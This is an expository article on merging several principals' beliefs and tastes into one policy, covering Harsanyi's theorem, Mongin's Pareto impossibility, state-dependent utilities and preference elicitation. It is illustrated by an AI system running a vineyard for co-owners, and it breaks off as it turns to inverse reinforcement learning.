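# Merging the beliefs and tastes of several principals into one policy: the Pareto impossibility and the ways around it

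## Acting for people who disagree about facts and values

Preference aggregation is the problem of combining several people's rankings of options into one. Trustees, governments and AI systems that take instructions from more than one person all face it. Uncertainty makes the problem harder because people can differ in what they expect to happen as well as in what they want to happen. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, trace the modern theory to two results. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that when everyone uses the same probabilities, a few mild conditions force the merged ranking to follow a weighted sum of what the people want. Forty years later Philippe Mongin proved that this no longer holds once their probabilities differ.

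Suppose Nadia and Tom own a small vineyard and have an AI system run it. They are the system's *principals*, the people it acts for. The system must either pick the grapes now or wait a week. Waiting gives a great vintage if the week stays dry and a ruined crop if it rains. Picking now gives an ordinary vintage either way. Nadia cares most about the vineyard's reputation, while Tom has a bank loan to pay off and dreads losing a crop. They also disagree about how likely it is to rain.

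A *state* is one complete way the uncertain facts could turn out. Here there are two, a dry week and a wet one. An *option* (decision theorists say "act") is a course of action, described by its outcome in each state. A principal's *belief* assigns a probability to each state, and a principal's *taste* is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states.

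| | Dry week | Wet week | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Nadia's utility if they wait | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Nadia's utility if they pick now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Tom's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Tom's utility if they wait | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Tom's utility if they pick now | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Nadia wants to wait and Tom wants to pick, mainly because their values differ. Nadia would wait if the chance of a dry week were above 40%, Tom only if it were above 70%. Both of their forecasts fall between those figures, so they would still disagree if they swapped forecasts. But if Tom's probability of a dry week rose to 80%, he would side with Nadia without any change in his values.

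### What a person's choices reveal

Hardly anyone has such a table in mind when they make a decision. Decision theorists justify writing one down by citing a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage started only from a person's preferences between options. He wanted to infer those preferences from decisions because he distrusted answers to introspective questions. He then proposed seven postulates that a consistent person's preferences should satisfy.

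The first is that preferences form an ordering, which means the person can compare any two options and the comparisons never run in a circle. The second comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property just before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

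Another postulate separates tastes from states by requiring that learning which state obtains never reverse a preference between two outcomes. Savage tested it on a person choosing whether to buy a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. She would surely change her mind on hearing that there was no water nearby. Savage answered that owning a racket is not an outcome. The outcomes are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim. Similarly, in the vineyard example, if rain ruins the neighbours' grapes and pushes up the price of Tom's wine, "ordinary vintage" is two outcomes, and the table needs a separate number for each.

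Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out what follows from the postulates. There is a probability function *q* on the states and a utility function *V* on the outcomes such that the person always prefers the option with the higher value of

V(option) = q(s₁)V(x₁) + q(s₂)V(x₂) + … + q(sₖ)V(xₖ),

where xⱼ is the outcome that the option gives in state sⱼ. The preferences fix *q* completely. They fix *V* up to its scale and zero point, so that *aV* + *b* does just as well for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Fahrenheit does the same job as Celsius.

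Simple bets illustrate how choices can determine these numbers. If Tom is indifferent between a bet that wins him a case of wine if the week is dry and one that wins him the same case if it is wet, his probability of a dry week is 0.5. For utilities, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, take a person's best and worst outcomes as the ends of a scale and use gambles to place everything else between them. Tom's 70 for an ordinary vintage means that he is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a 70% chance of a great vintage with a 30% chance of ruin.

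Because the scale and zero point of each person's utilities are arbitrary, Tom's 70 and Nadia's 40 do not show that Tom would enjoy an ordinary vintage more than she would. If all of Tom's utilities were multiplied by ten, he would make the same choices. Any comparison between the two people has to be based on something other than these numbers.

The table is also a simplification, since Savage's proof needs infinitely many states. A later framework by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann gets a similar result with finitely many states by building lotteries into the outcomes. Savage also knew that people violate his postulates. The main use he saw for them was "to police my own decisions for consistency".

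Savage thought that two honest people with consistent beliefs could talk freely, reason without error, and still give different probabilities to the same event. Evidence often brings opinions closer together, but he did not guarantee that it would do so on every question. So a system that acts for Nadia and Tom cannot assume that one of them has made a mistake just because her probability is 0.6 and his is 0.5.

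### The Pareto principle

The system needs a *merged preference*, a single ranking of options by which it acts. The obvious first demand on that ranking is that it respect whatever its principals agree on. This is the *Pareto principle*, and Mongin (2016) describes it as one of the building blocks of traditional welfare economics, in an article that goes on to criticise it. It comes in several forms:

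- *Pareto indifference*: if every principal is indifferent between two options, the merged preference is indifferent too.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every principal prefers A to B, the merged preference ranks A above B.
- *Strict Pareto*: if no principal prefers B to A and at least one prefers A to B, the merged preference ranks A above B.
- *Strong Pareto*: Pareto indifference and strict Pareto together.

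Suppose a merchant offers to buy the grapes on the vine today, at a poor price. Nadia gives the sale a utility of 10 and picking now 40, while Tom gives them 45 and 70. Both prefer picking now, so under weak Pareto the system must rank it above selling. If a better price left Tom indifferent between the two while Nadia still preferred picking, strict Pareto would still require that ranking, but weak Pareto would not.

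In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin assumes that the principals' preferences and the merged preference all fit expected utility, in the Anscombe and Aumann version, and that the principals all share a strict preference between at least one pair of options. Under these assumptions, weak Pareto implies Pareto indifference and strict Pareto implies strong Pareto, so anyone who accepts one of the four forms of Pareto is also committed to Pareto indifference.

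The principle seems hard to object to at first. It doesn't apply to the choice between waiting and picking, where Nadia and Tom disagree, so it cannot favour either of them. It doesn't require comparing Nadia's gains with Tom's losses. And a system that sold to the merchant against both owners' wishes would hardly be acting for either. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, grant that the condition has an "apparently innocent formulation", but they reject it for cases where agreement rests on contradictory beliefs.

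The principle applies here to options, before anyone knows the weather, which economists call the *ex ante* version. The *ex post* version applies only to outcomes, once the uncertainty is gone. Nadia and Tom both prefer a great vintage to a ruined crop, and that agreement doesn't depend on a forecast, but an agreement to wait would depend on both of their forecasts.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi worked with options whose probabilities come as part of their description, as they do at a roulette table. Everybody therefore uses the same probabilities from the start. He assumed that each person's preferences over such lotteries fit expected utility, that the merged preference fits it as well, and that Pareto indifference holds. It follows that the merged utility function *W* must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

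W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

Harsanyi described the philosophical assumptions behind this as "almost trivial". The conclusion is surprisingly strong, given that the assumptions don't include the claim that utilities should be added up.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that uses very little mathematics. Ann and Bob each get a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann ranks apples between the two, and Bob ranks strawberries between them. The merged scale assigns 1 to the outcome where both get a banana, 0 to the outcome where both get a coconut, and an unknown value, *x*, to the outcome where Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

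Consider two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Both gambles give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry. Each of them is therefore indifferent between the gambles, and by Pareto indifference the merged preference is too. The first gamble is worth half of *x*. The second is worth half of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". So *x* is the sum of the values of those two outcomes.

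We still need values for the lopsided outcomes. Let Ann's utility for an apple be *a*, meaning she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. Bob gets a coconut either way, so he is indifferent too, and Pareto indifference applies again. If "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob" has the value *w* on the merged scale, then "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" must have the value *aw*. Similarly, if Bob's utility for a strawberry is *s* and "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob" has the value *v*, then "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob" must have the value *sv*. Hence *x* = *aw* + *sv*, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

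In the vineyard example, suppose that Nadia and Tom both accept a weather service's figure of 60% for a dry week. Waiting then has an expected utility of 60 for each owner, while picking has an expected utility of 40 for Nadia and 70 for Tom. If the system weights the owners equally, waiting scores 60 and picking scores 55, so it waits. It gets the same answer if it first merges the utilities, which makes an ordinary vintage worth 55, and then takes the expectation. The order makes no difference because the same probabilities multiply both owners' utilities.

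The weights matter, because the system picks if Nadia's weight falls below one third. The theorem does not settle what the weights should be. Pareto indifference alone does not even make them positive, since a system that always did the opposite of what Tom wanted would satisfy it. Strong Pareto makes every weight positive, but somebody still has to decide how a step on Nadia's scale compares with a step on Tom's.

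Harsanyi took the theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities come from choices between gambles. They reflect a person's attitude to risk, and treating them as measures of well-being requires a further argument. Mongin and Pivato think such an argument may be available, but that the theorem does not provide it. An agent that needs only a consistent ranking can use the formula without settling the matter, as long as the weighted sum is not taken as a measure of well-being.

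In 1967, Peter Diamond challenged a different assumption, that the merged preference should satisfy expected utility theory. Suppose the agent can either give an indivisible good to the first of two people or toss a coin to decide who gets it. With equal weights, the two options have the same expected total, so the merged preference must be indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better because it gives the second person a fair chance. Harsanyi replied that whoever chooses for society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, and Sen pointed out that those standards were what was in dispute. Diamond's objection has force when principals care about how the agent treats them as well as what they end up with.

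Researchers developed these results with people and institutions in mind. Mongin (1994) calls the holder of Harsanyi's merged preference a "social planner" or "moral observer", while Gilboa and colleagues write "society". In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin's "observer" consults "experts", as when an insurer asks a panel which new policy to market and knows only the panel's rankings. An AI system with several principals is now in the same position, and the algebra applies unchanged because it does not depend on who or what holds the merged preference.

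The proof does need the shared probabilities. Suppose Bob thinks the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. The first gamble then gives him his strawberry with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. He therefore prefers the first, so he is no longer indifferent and the proof fails at its first step. People rarely disagree about coins, but Pivato and Tchouante point to macroeconomics, climate change and pandemics as fields where it is unclear how to assign precise probabilities, and they doubt that an objective probability exists for a hypothetical war in 2060.

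Without the weather service, Nadia's probability returns to 0.6 and Tom's to 0.5. With equal weights, the system should wait if it uses Nadia's probability (60 against 55) and pick if it uses Tom's (50 against 55). Harsanyi's theorem gives no grounds for choosing between the two probabilities. Could any single belief and set of weights let the system maximise expected utility and still respect everything its two principals agree on?

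## The impossibility theorem and what drives it

No single belief and set of weights will do that, unless the system simply copies one of its owners. Mongin proved this in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, which appeared in 1998. He assumed that both principals and the merged preference fit expected utility in the Anscombe and Aumann version, each with one belief and with one utility function that stays the same in every state. The principals' beliefs differ. So do their tastes, in the sense that no change of scale, zero point or sign turns one utility function into the other. Under those assumptions:

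- Pareto indifference holds exactly when the merged preference copies one principal's belief and either copies or reverses that principal's taste.
- Weak Pareto holds exactly when the merged preference copies one principal's belief and taste.
- Strict Pareto cannot hold at all, and neither can strong Pareto.

Mongin calls a principal an *overall dictator* if the merged preference reproduces both that principal's belief and taste. The term is a little stronger than the result. In Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, a dictator gets his way whatever the others prefer. Mongin worked with one fixed set of preferences, which Dietrich (2021) calls a single-profile approach in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. Mongin's dictator is therefore just the person whose ranking matches the merged one. The system could match Nadia's ranking this year and Tom's next year, after both had changed their minds,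 without contradicting the theorem, but at any given time it would be acting on one owner's ranking.

### Two plans for one crop

Nadia and Tom meet Mongin's conditions even with their original forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5. The problem is easier to see when their forecasts are further apart, so suppose Nadia puts the chance of a dry week at 0.9 and Tom at 0.2. Their tastes haven't changed, so an ordinary vintage is still worth 40 to Nadia, 70 to Tom and, with equal weights, 55 to the system.

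A winemaker offers the principals two plans for handling the crop. Each plan uses a safe method in one kind of week and a risky method in the other. The safe method always gives an ordinary vintage, while the risky one gives either a great vintage or a ruined crop. Everyone accepts the winemaker's odds for those two outcomes.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| If the week is dry | 50% chance of a great vintage, otherwise ruin | Ordinary vintage |
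| If the week is wet | Ordinary vintage | 60% chance of a great vintage, otherwise ruin |
| Nadia's expected utility | 49 | 42 |
| Tom's expected utility | 66 | 62 |
| Merged utility in a dry week | 50 | 55 |
| Merged utility in a wet week | 55 | 60 |

Plan A calls for a gamble if the week is dry and an ordinary vintage if it rains. Nadia prefers either gamble to an ordinary vintage, and she expects a dry week. Tom prefers the ordinary vintage, and he expects rain. Both therefore prefer plan A, so weak Pareto requires the system to prefer it too.

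But by the system's own utilities, plan B is better whether the week is dry or wet. Plan B therefore has the higher expected utility whatever probability the system gives to a dry week, so changing how the forecasts are merged won't help.

Changing the weights won't help either. If the system values an ordinary vintage at some other number between 40 and 70, the winemaker can set the dry-week gamble just below that number and the wet-week gamble just above it, and the conflict comes back. It goes away only if the system values an ordinary vintage at exactly 40 or 70, which means adopting Nadia's taste or Tom's.

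The Pareto principle requires us to respect Nadia and Tom's agreement on plan A, but there is some reason to doubt that we should, because they can't both have good forecasts.

### The proof

The general proof is short. Let p₁, u₁ and V₁ be Nadia's beliefs, utility function and expected utility for an option. Let p₂, u₂ and V₂ be Tom's, and let p₀, u₀ and V₀ be the merged ones. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can set the utility of a ruined crop to 0 on all three scales.

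The proof begins by showing that V₀ is a weighted sum of V₁ and V₂. By Pareto indifference, two options with the same V₁ and the same V₂ must also have the same V₀, so V₀ depends on an option only through those two numbers. Now let a roulette wheel choose between two options. The wheel averages V₁, V₂ and V₀ in the same proportions. A quantity that depends only on V₁ and V₂, and that averages whenever they do, has to be a weighted sum of them plus a constant. With these zero points the constant is 0, so for every option *f*

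V₀(f) = a₁V₁(f) + a₂V₂(f).

This is Harsanyi's formula again. It still holds here because Nadia and Tom disagree only about the weather, and this step uses only the wheel, whose odds they agree on.

Next, take an option that gives some outcome *x* in state *s* and a ruined crop in every other state. Only state *s* contributes anything to its value, so the formula shrinks to

p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(x).

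Dividing by p₀(s) gives the merged utility function:

u₀(x) = [a₁p₁(s)/p₀(s)] u₁(x) + [a₂p₂(s)/p₀(s)] u₂(x).

The two brackets measure how much Nadia's taste and Tom's taste count in state *s*. Disagreement about facts enters the merged values through these brackets. With equal weights and forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2 for a dry week, Nadia's taste counts four and a half times as much as Tom's if the week is dry (0.9 to 0.2), and his counts eight times as much as hers if it is wet (0.8 to 0.1). The merged belief p₀ divides both brackets, so it cancels out of the ratio, and no choice of p₀ can equalize their influence.

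An ordinary vintage, then, is worth about 45% of a great one in a dry week and about 67% in a wet week. A system that added up its owners' expected utilities would therefore take a 50% gamble in dry weather and refuse the same gamble in the rain. This would let it follow their agreement on plan A, but it would break Savage's rule that learning the state should never reverse a preference between two outcomes.

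If the merged preference has a single utility function, u₀ has to come out the same in every state. Nadia's and Tom's tastes differ, so there is only one way to write u₀ as a combination of u₁ and u₂, and each bracket must therefore keep the same value from state to state. Call Nadia's value c₁. Then a₁p₁(s) = c₁p₀(s) in every state. Probabilities sum to one, so adding this up over all the states gives a₁ = c₁. Hence, if a₁ isn't zero, p₁(s) = p₀(s) everywhere, and the merged belief is Nadia's belief. In the same way, if a₂ isn't zero, the merged belief is Tom's. (A state with p₀(s) = 0 rules out the division, but the equation before it then forces a₁p₁(s) and a₂p₂(s) to be zero as well, so the conclusion stands.)

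Nadia and Tom have different beliefs, and the merged belief can't equal both, so at most one weight is non-zero. The weights can't both be zero, because the system would then be indifferent between all options. Suppose Nadia has the non-zero weight. The merged belief is then hers, and u₀ is a₁ times u₁. If a₁ is positive, she is an overall dictator. If it is negative, the system uses her forecast to pursue the opposite of what she wants.

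Weak Pareto excludes the negative case, since both owners prefer a great vintage to a ruined crop and a system that reversed Nadia's taste would prefer the ruined crop. Strict Pareto also excludes the positive case, so even dictatorship is no solution here. Nadia is indifferent between an ordinary vintage and a 40% chance of a great one, while Tom prefers the ordinary vintage by 70 to 40. Strict Pareto therefore requires the system to prefer the ordinary vintage, but a system that copies Nadia is indifferent.

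### Why both disagreements matter

Mongin and Pivato illustrate the problem roughly by counting terms. With two states and two principals, the merged expected utility has two terms, while the weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities has four, one for each state and principal. The four terms can reduce to two if one principal's two terms drop out, which is dictatorship, or if the terms share a common factor.

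If the owners share a belief, their influence stays in the same ratio in both states, and Harsanyi's theorem applies again. If they instead share a taste, valuing every outcome alike, the merged utility function can be the one they share, and the merged belief is a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2 merge into 0.55. The impossibility arises only when the owners disagree about both the weather and the wine.

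The theorem also applies equally whether Tom values an ordinary vintage at 70 or at 42, although at 42 he and Nadia hardly differ. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when tastes are close enough, a non-dictatorial merger is possible if it only has to work approximately. If Tom's value is 42 and the system uses Nadia's utilities with the averaged forecast of 0.55, its figure for any option differs from the average of the two owners' expected utilities by at most 1 point out of 100. The system might still overrule a preference they share, but only when their average gain from the preferred option is 1 point or less. If Tom's value is 70, the error can reach 15 points.

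### More than two principals

With three or more principals there is more room for partial forms of dictatorship, and Mongin distinguishes several:

- A *probability dictator* is a principal whose belief is the merged belief.
- A *utility dictator* is a principal whose taste is the merged taste, up to scale and zero point.
- An *overall dictator* is both.
- An *inverse* utility dictator or overall dictator fits the same description, except that the merged taste reverses the principal's own.

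Mongin now needs a stronger assumption than that the principals differ from one another. Utility functions are *affinely independent* if none equals a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, where the weights may be negative. Beliefs are *linearly independent* if none is a weighted sum of the others.

He gives an equivalent test for tastes in terms of choices. For each principal, there must be a pair of lotteries between which only that principal has a preference. Nadia and Tom pass. Tom is indifferent between an ordinary vintage and a 70% chance of a great one, while Nadia prefers the gamble. Nadia is indifferent between an ordinary vintage and a 40% chance of a great one, while Tom prefers the ordinary vintage.

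People whose tastes are this independent always share at least one preference. They all prefer an equal-chance draw from the lotteries that each of them favours in these pairs to an equal-chance draw from the ones they reject. Mongin therefore doesn't have to assume any shared preference when tastes are independent.

His results for any number of principals are as follows.

| | Pareto indifference | Weak Pareto | Strict Pareto |
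|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs are linearly independent | A utility dictator or an inverse one | A utility dictator | A utility dictator, and everyone's tastes match up to scale, zero point and sign |
| Tastes are affinely independent | A probability dictator | A probability dictator | A probability dictator, and everyone has the same belief |
| Both | An overall dictator or an inverse one | An overall dictator | Impossible |

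When tastes are independent, anyone with a non-zero weight must have the merged belief, by the same argument as before. More than one person can still have influence if they share that belief. If a third owner shared Nadia's forecast of 0.9, the system could adopt 0.9 and blend the tastes of those two owners while ignoring Tom. When beliefs are independent, anyone with a non-zero weight must have the merged taste or its reverse, and the system can average the forecasts of people who share that taste.

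If neither kind of independence holds, a genuine compromise can exist. Suppose a third owner, Rosa, puts the chance of a dry week at 0.3. She cares even more about the vineyard's reputation than Nadia does, so she values an ordinary vintage at only 10, with a great one still at 100 and ruin at 0. Let the weights be 3 for Nadia, 2 for Tom and 3 for Rosa. The table multiplies each owner's weight, probability and utility and adds the results.

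| | Great vintage | Ordinary vintage |
|---|---|---|
| Dry week | 270 + 40 + 90 = 400 | 108 + 28 + 9 = 145 |
| Wet week | 30 + 160 + 210 = 400 | 12 + 112 + 21 = 145 |

The totals are the same in both weeks, so the system can act as an expected utility maximiser with a probability of 0.5 for a dry week and a utility of 36.25 for an ordinary vintage. None of the owners has that probability or that utility. All the weights are positive, so the system satisfies even strong Pareto.

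It works because Rosa's utility function is twice Nadia's minus Tom's, a dependence that Mongin's condition excludes. In a dry week Nadia's taste counts for too much compared with Tom's, and Rosa's taste offsets this. But the owners can't choose the weights freely. Equal weights, for instance, would make an ordinary vintage worth about 38% of a great one in a dry week and 42% in a wet one. If Rosa's forecast and her taste both lay between those of the other two, no set of positive weights would work.

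The compromise also breaks easily if we add one more outcome, selling the grapes on the vine to the merchant, which Nadia values at 10 and Tom at 45. The three tastes stay affinely dependent only if Rosa values the sale at 2 × 10 − 45 = −25, which is worse than losing the whole crop. If she gives it any other value, the tastes are affinely independent. Since the owners' forecasts also all differ, only one owner can then have any weight, and the system again copies a single owner.

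Mongin describes the independence conditions as more technical and less interpretable than the simple ones for two people. Linearly independent beliefs for *n* principals require at least *n* states, so three owners who distinguish only dry weeks from wet ones can't have linearly independent beliefs. Affinely independent tastes require at least *n* + 1 outcomes. But an agent that makes many kinds of decisions for a few people will face far more outcomes than it has principals. One person's utilities would then be an exact combination of everyone else's only by coincidence, so such an agent can't rely on the exceptions.

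### Earlier theorems and what each one added

Economists had encountered the problem well before Mongin. Mongin and Pivato write that Ross Starr in 1973 and Peter Hammond in 1981 foreshadowed the result, using strong assumptions about commodities and consumers' utility functions. They also credit the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, whose 1968 remarks on agreements like plan A prompted the first general theorem.

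That theorem came from Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*. "Separate aggregation" means that a group forms its belief from its members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone, so how much Tom's forecast counts cannot depend on how much he dreads losing a crop. Hylland and Zeckhauser also required that the way of merging beliefs respect unanimity, and that the whole procedure never choose an option when every member, judging by their own beliefs and values, would prefer another. They proved that only dictatorial procedures for merging beliefs meet these demands.

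Separation is an attractive requirement because it keeps wishes from influencing forecasts. It is also an obvious possible cause of the impossibility, so a group might avoid that result by letting values influence how it merges beliefs. Hylland and Zeckhauser's framework also differs from Mongin's in that they studied procedures that must handle many possible combinations of beliefs and values. Mongin and Pivato note that Hylland and Zeckhauser used a version of Arrow's independence condition and did not use Harsanyi's theorem.

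In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish asked whether any expected utility ranking could respect the preferences that two people share. They worked with lotteries in the style of Anscombe and Aumann, and Mongin credits them with the two-person version of his result. They allowed the compromise to have any belief and any utility function, however someone arrives at them, so the impossibility does not come from aggregating beliefs and utilities separately. Two years later, in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, they let utilities vary with the state and found that the conditions for a compromise between two people were still very restrictive.

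Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, moved the problem into Savage's framework and extended it to any number of people. That framework has no lotteries with known probabilities, so Mongin used Savage's assumption that people can divide events into ever smaller ones to show that the merged value is a weighted sum. His 1993 working paper of the same title describes the constraint on any solution as "overdetermined", because the merged utility and the merged belief both have to be weighted sums of the individual ones. Hylland and Zeckhauser had assumed that beliefs and tastes are merged separately. In Mongin's version, the Pareto principle itself leads to a merged belief built from beliefs and a merged taste built from tastes, and these two requirements conflict.

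Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, call the 1995 theorem Mongin's most celebrated result in this field. They think it challenged both Harsanyi and the way economists often judge institutions such as financial markets, by whether everyone expects to gain from them, because the people trading in a market may well have different beliefs.

The 1998 article returned to the case of finitely many states and shortened the proofs. Its main purpose was to test whether utilities that vary with the state offer a satisfactory way out of the impossibility, and Mongin concluded that they don't.

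Later researchers tried weakening the standard of rationality, most of them by relaxing the sure-thing principle, which Mongin and Pivato describe as Savage's crucial axiom. But the impossibility still holds under the much weaker condition of *statewise dominance*, which requires that an option with the better outcome in every state be ranked as the better option. The winemaker's plans illustrate this, because plan B beats plan A in every state by the merged utilities, without any calculation with probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reports a similar finding by Stéphane Zuber from 2016 and adds a further impossibility for a broad class of preferences that leave some options unranked. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* treats the conflict as a trade-off. Its rule mixes a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities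 with a separate social expected utility. Unless people have essentially the same beliefs, insisting fully on either the Pareto principle or statewise dominance means giving up the other.

### What could give way

A system with several principals has to drop at least one of the assumptions behind the theorem. The candidates are these:

- It could let its utility function vary with the state, as the plain sum of expected utilities does, although its choices would then no longer reveal a definite belief.
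- It could adopt a weaker standard of rationality than expected utility, but the standard would have to be so weak that it allowed violations of statewise dominance.
- It could stop honouring every unanimous preference and apply the Pareto principle only to options whose outcome probabilities all the principals agree on, as Gilboa and colleagues propose.
- It could work with a set of beliefs instead of a single one, though *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) contains impossibility results for that case as well.
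- Its principals could remove one of the two disagreements, for example by sharing their evidence until their forecasts match.
- Its principals could accept a dictator and let one person's belief and taste settle the decision, provided they can live without strict Pareto.

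## Obtaining each principal's beliefs and tastes

Most of these ways around the impossibility treat a disagreement about the weather differently from a disagreement about wine, so the system needs each owner's forecast and utilities separately. A ranking of options may not be enough. The insurer in Mongin's example can apply the Pareto principle using only the experts' rankings, but to merge their probabilities and utilities separately, he also has to work out what those are.

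The choices of a principal who satisfies Savage's postulates determine both their beliefs and their tastes, but only if we agree in advance to give each outcome the same utility in every state.

### Two descriptions of the same choices

Here are two descriptions of Tom, with his original forecast.

| | Dry week | Wet week |
|---|---|---|
| **Description 1:** probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Utility of a great vintage | 100 | 100 |
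| Utility of an ordinary vintage | 70 | 70 |
| Utility of a ruined crop | 0 | 0 |
| **Description 2:** probability | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Utility of a great vintage | 50 | 100 |
| Utility of an ordinary vintage | 35 | 70 |
| Utility of a ruined crop | 0 | 0 |

We get from one to the other by doubling the weight on a dry week, halving every utility in a dry week, and rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one. This cuts every option's expected utility by a third, so Tom's ranking doesn't change. Waiting falls from 50 to 33.3, picking now from 70 to 46.7, and the winemaker's plan A from 60 to 40. Tom's choices determine only the product of probability and utility in each state, so we can multiply one and divide the other by the same number.

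Earlier we took Tom's indifference between two bets on a case of wine to mean that his probability of a dry week was 0.5. That assumed the case was worth the same to him in either week. If it is worth twice as much to him in a wet week, the same indifference means that his probability of a dry week is 2/3. We can't tell from his indifference alone which is true.

Savage's rule that learning the state never reverses a preference can't settle which description to use, because Tom ranks the outcomes the same way in both weeks under both descriptions. Mongin credits Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane with stressing that choosing the description with constant utilities partly begs the question. The choice also matters in practice, because a system that averaged Tom's forecast with Nadia's 0.6 would get 0.55 from one description and 0.63 from the other.

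Sometimes constant utilities are clearly the wrong assumption. The standard example has two states, one in which the person lives and one in which she dies. If she pays a lot for life insurance, we can't tell from the premium whether she expects to die soon or her family would need the money more if she did.

### What happens to the impossibility

If utilities may vary with the state, the merged preference can have state-dependent utilities too. In his 1998 article, Mongin kept the rest of expected utility theory and found that a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, with positive weights, then satisfies every form of the Pareto principle, whatever the principals believe and want. He also showed that only such sums satisfy strict Pareto, provided the principals share at least one strict preference.

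The drawback is that the merged preference no longer determines a definite belief, so, as Mongin observed, avoiding the paradox this way also means giving up Bayesianism. With forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2 for a dry week and equal weight on each owner, a great vintage contributes 55 to the average of their expected utilities if the week is dry and 45 if it is wet, while an ordinary vintage contributes 25 and 30. If we assume that a great vintage is worth 100 in either week, the system's probability of a dry week is 0.55. If we assume instead that an ordinary vintage is worth 55 in either week, the probability is about 0.45. Other assumptions can give any other probability between 0 and 1, and the system's behaviour provides no evidence for one over another.

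### Asking about a hypothetical forecast

In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed solving this problem by also asking a person what she would prefer if her probabilities were some given set of numbers.

Suppose the system asks Tom to assume that a dry week has a 50% chance and to compare two prospects. One gives a great vintage if the week is dry and ruin otherwise. The other gives a 50% chance of a great vintage if the week is wet and ruin otherwise. If he is indifferent, the gain from ruin to a great vintage must be worth twice as much to him in a wet week. Under his actual beliefs, he is indifferent between a great vintage only if the week is dry and a great vintage only if it is wet. Since the gain is worth twice as much to him in a wet week, he must think a dry week is twice as likely as a wet one, so his probability of a dry week is 2/3.

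The hypothetical forecast can be any forecast that gives every state some chance. The procedure also assumes that Tom's ranking of outcomes within each state stays the same when he imagines the new forecast. Otherwise, we could learn nothing about his real preferences from his imagined ones.

Mongin doubted that people can always make sense of a question that asks for their preferences based on a probability that isn't theirs. Jacques Drèze objected that the answers are only verbal and therefore unreliable. Mongin used the procedure anyway because the alternatives he knew gave only a partial answer, raised the same practical difficulty or departed further from standard theory. The question seems easiest to answer when the imagined forecast could plausibly come from a source the principal trusts, such as a weather service.

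Much of the impossibility returns once the procedure has fixed everyone's beliefs. Mongin gave all the principals the same hypothetical forecast and applied the Pareto principle to both their hypothetical and their real preferences. Under the shared forecast, Harsanyi's theorem gives each taste a weight that stays the same in every state. Under the real forecasts, disagreement about the facts makes those weights vary from state to state, as the proof of the impossibility showed. If the principals' tastes are affinely independent, the Pareto principle can hold for both sets of preferences only if the merged belief matches one principal's relative probabilities for the states in question.

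Nadia's and Tom's tastes differ in both kinds of week, so the system has to copy one of them again. Other pairs leave the system more choice. Mongin imagines an adventurous holidaymaker and a quiet one. In good weather, the adventurous one cares only whether they go rock climbing or canoeing, and the quiet one cares only whether they have a picnic or a swim. In bad weather, neither cares about any of these activities. The merged belief then has to match one holidaymaker's belief about how likely the various kinds of good weather are, but it need not do so for bad weather.

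He found a similar result for tastes. If no principal's tastes vary within some group of states, and the principals' beliefs about those states are linearly independent, the merged taste must match one principal's taste there. The merged policy could therefore use one principal's beliefs about some events and another principal's tastes in others.

With three principals, none has to be a dictator if their tastes are dependent in every state. Mongin gives an example with three states in which each principal rules out a different state and thinks the other two equally likely. The merged belief assigns each state a probability of one third. He concludes that state-dependent utility neither removes the paradox nor fully restores it.

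### Learning from behaviour and ratings

An AI system rarely gets a complete ranking of options from anyone, so it may have to learn from what its principals do, or from how they rate what it does. The first approach is called inverse reinforcement learning. It infers a *reward function*, which corresponds to a taste, from a record of someone's behaviour.

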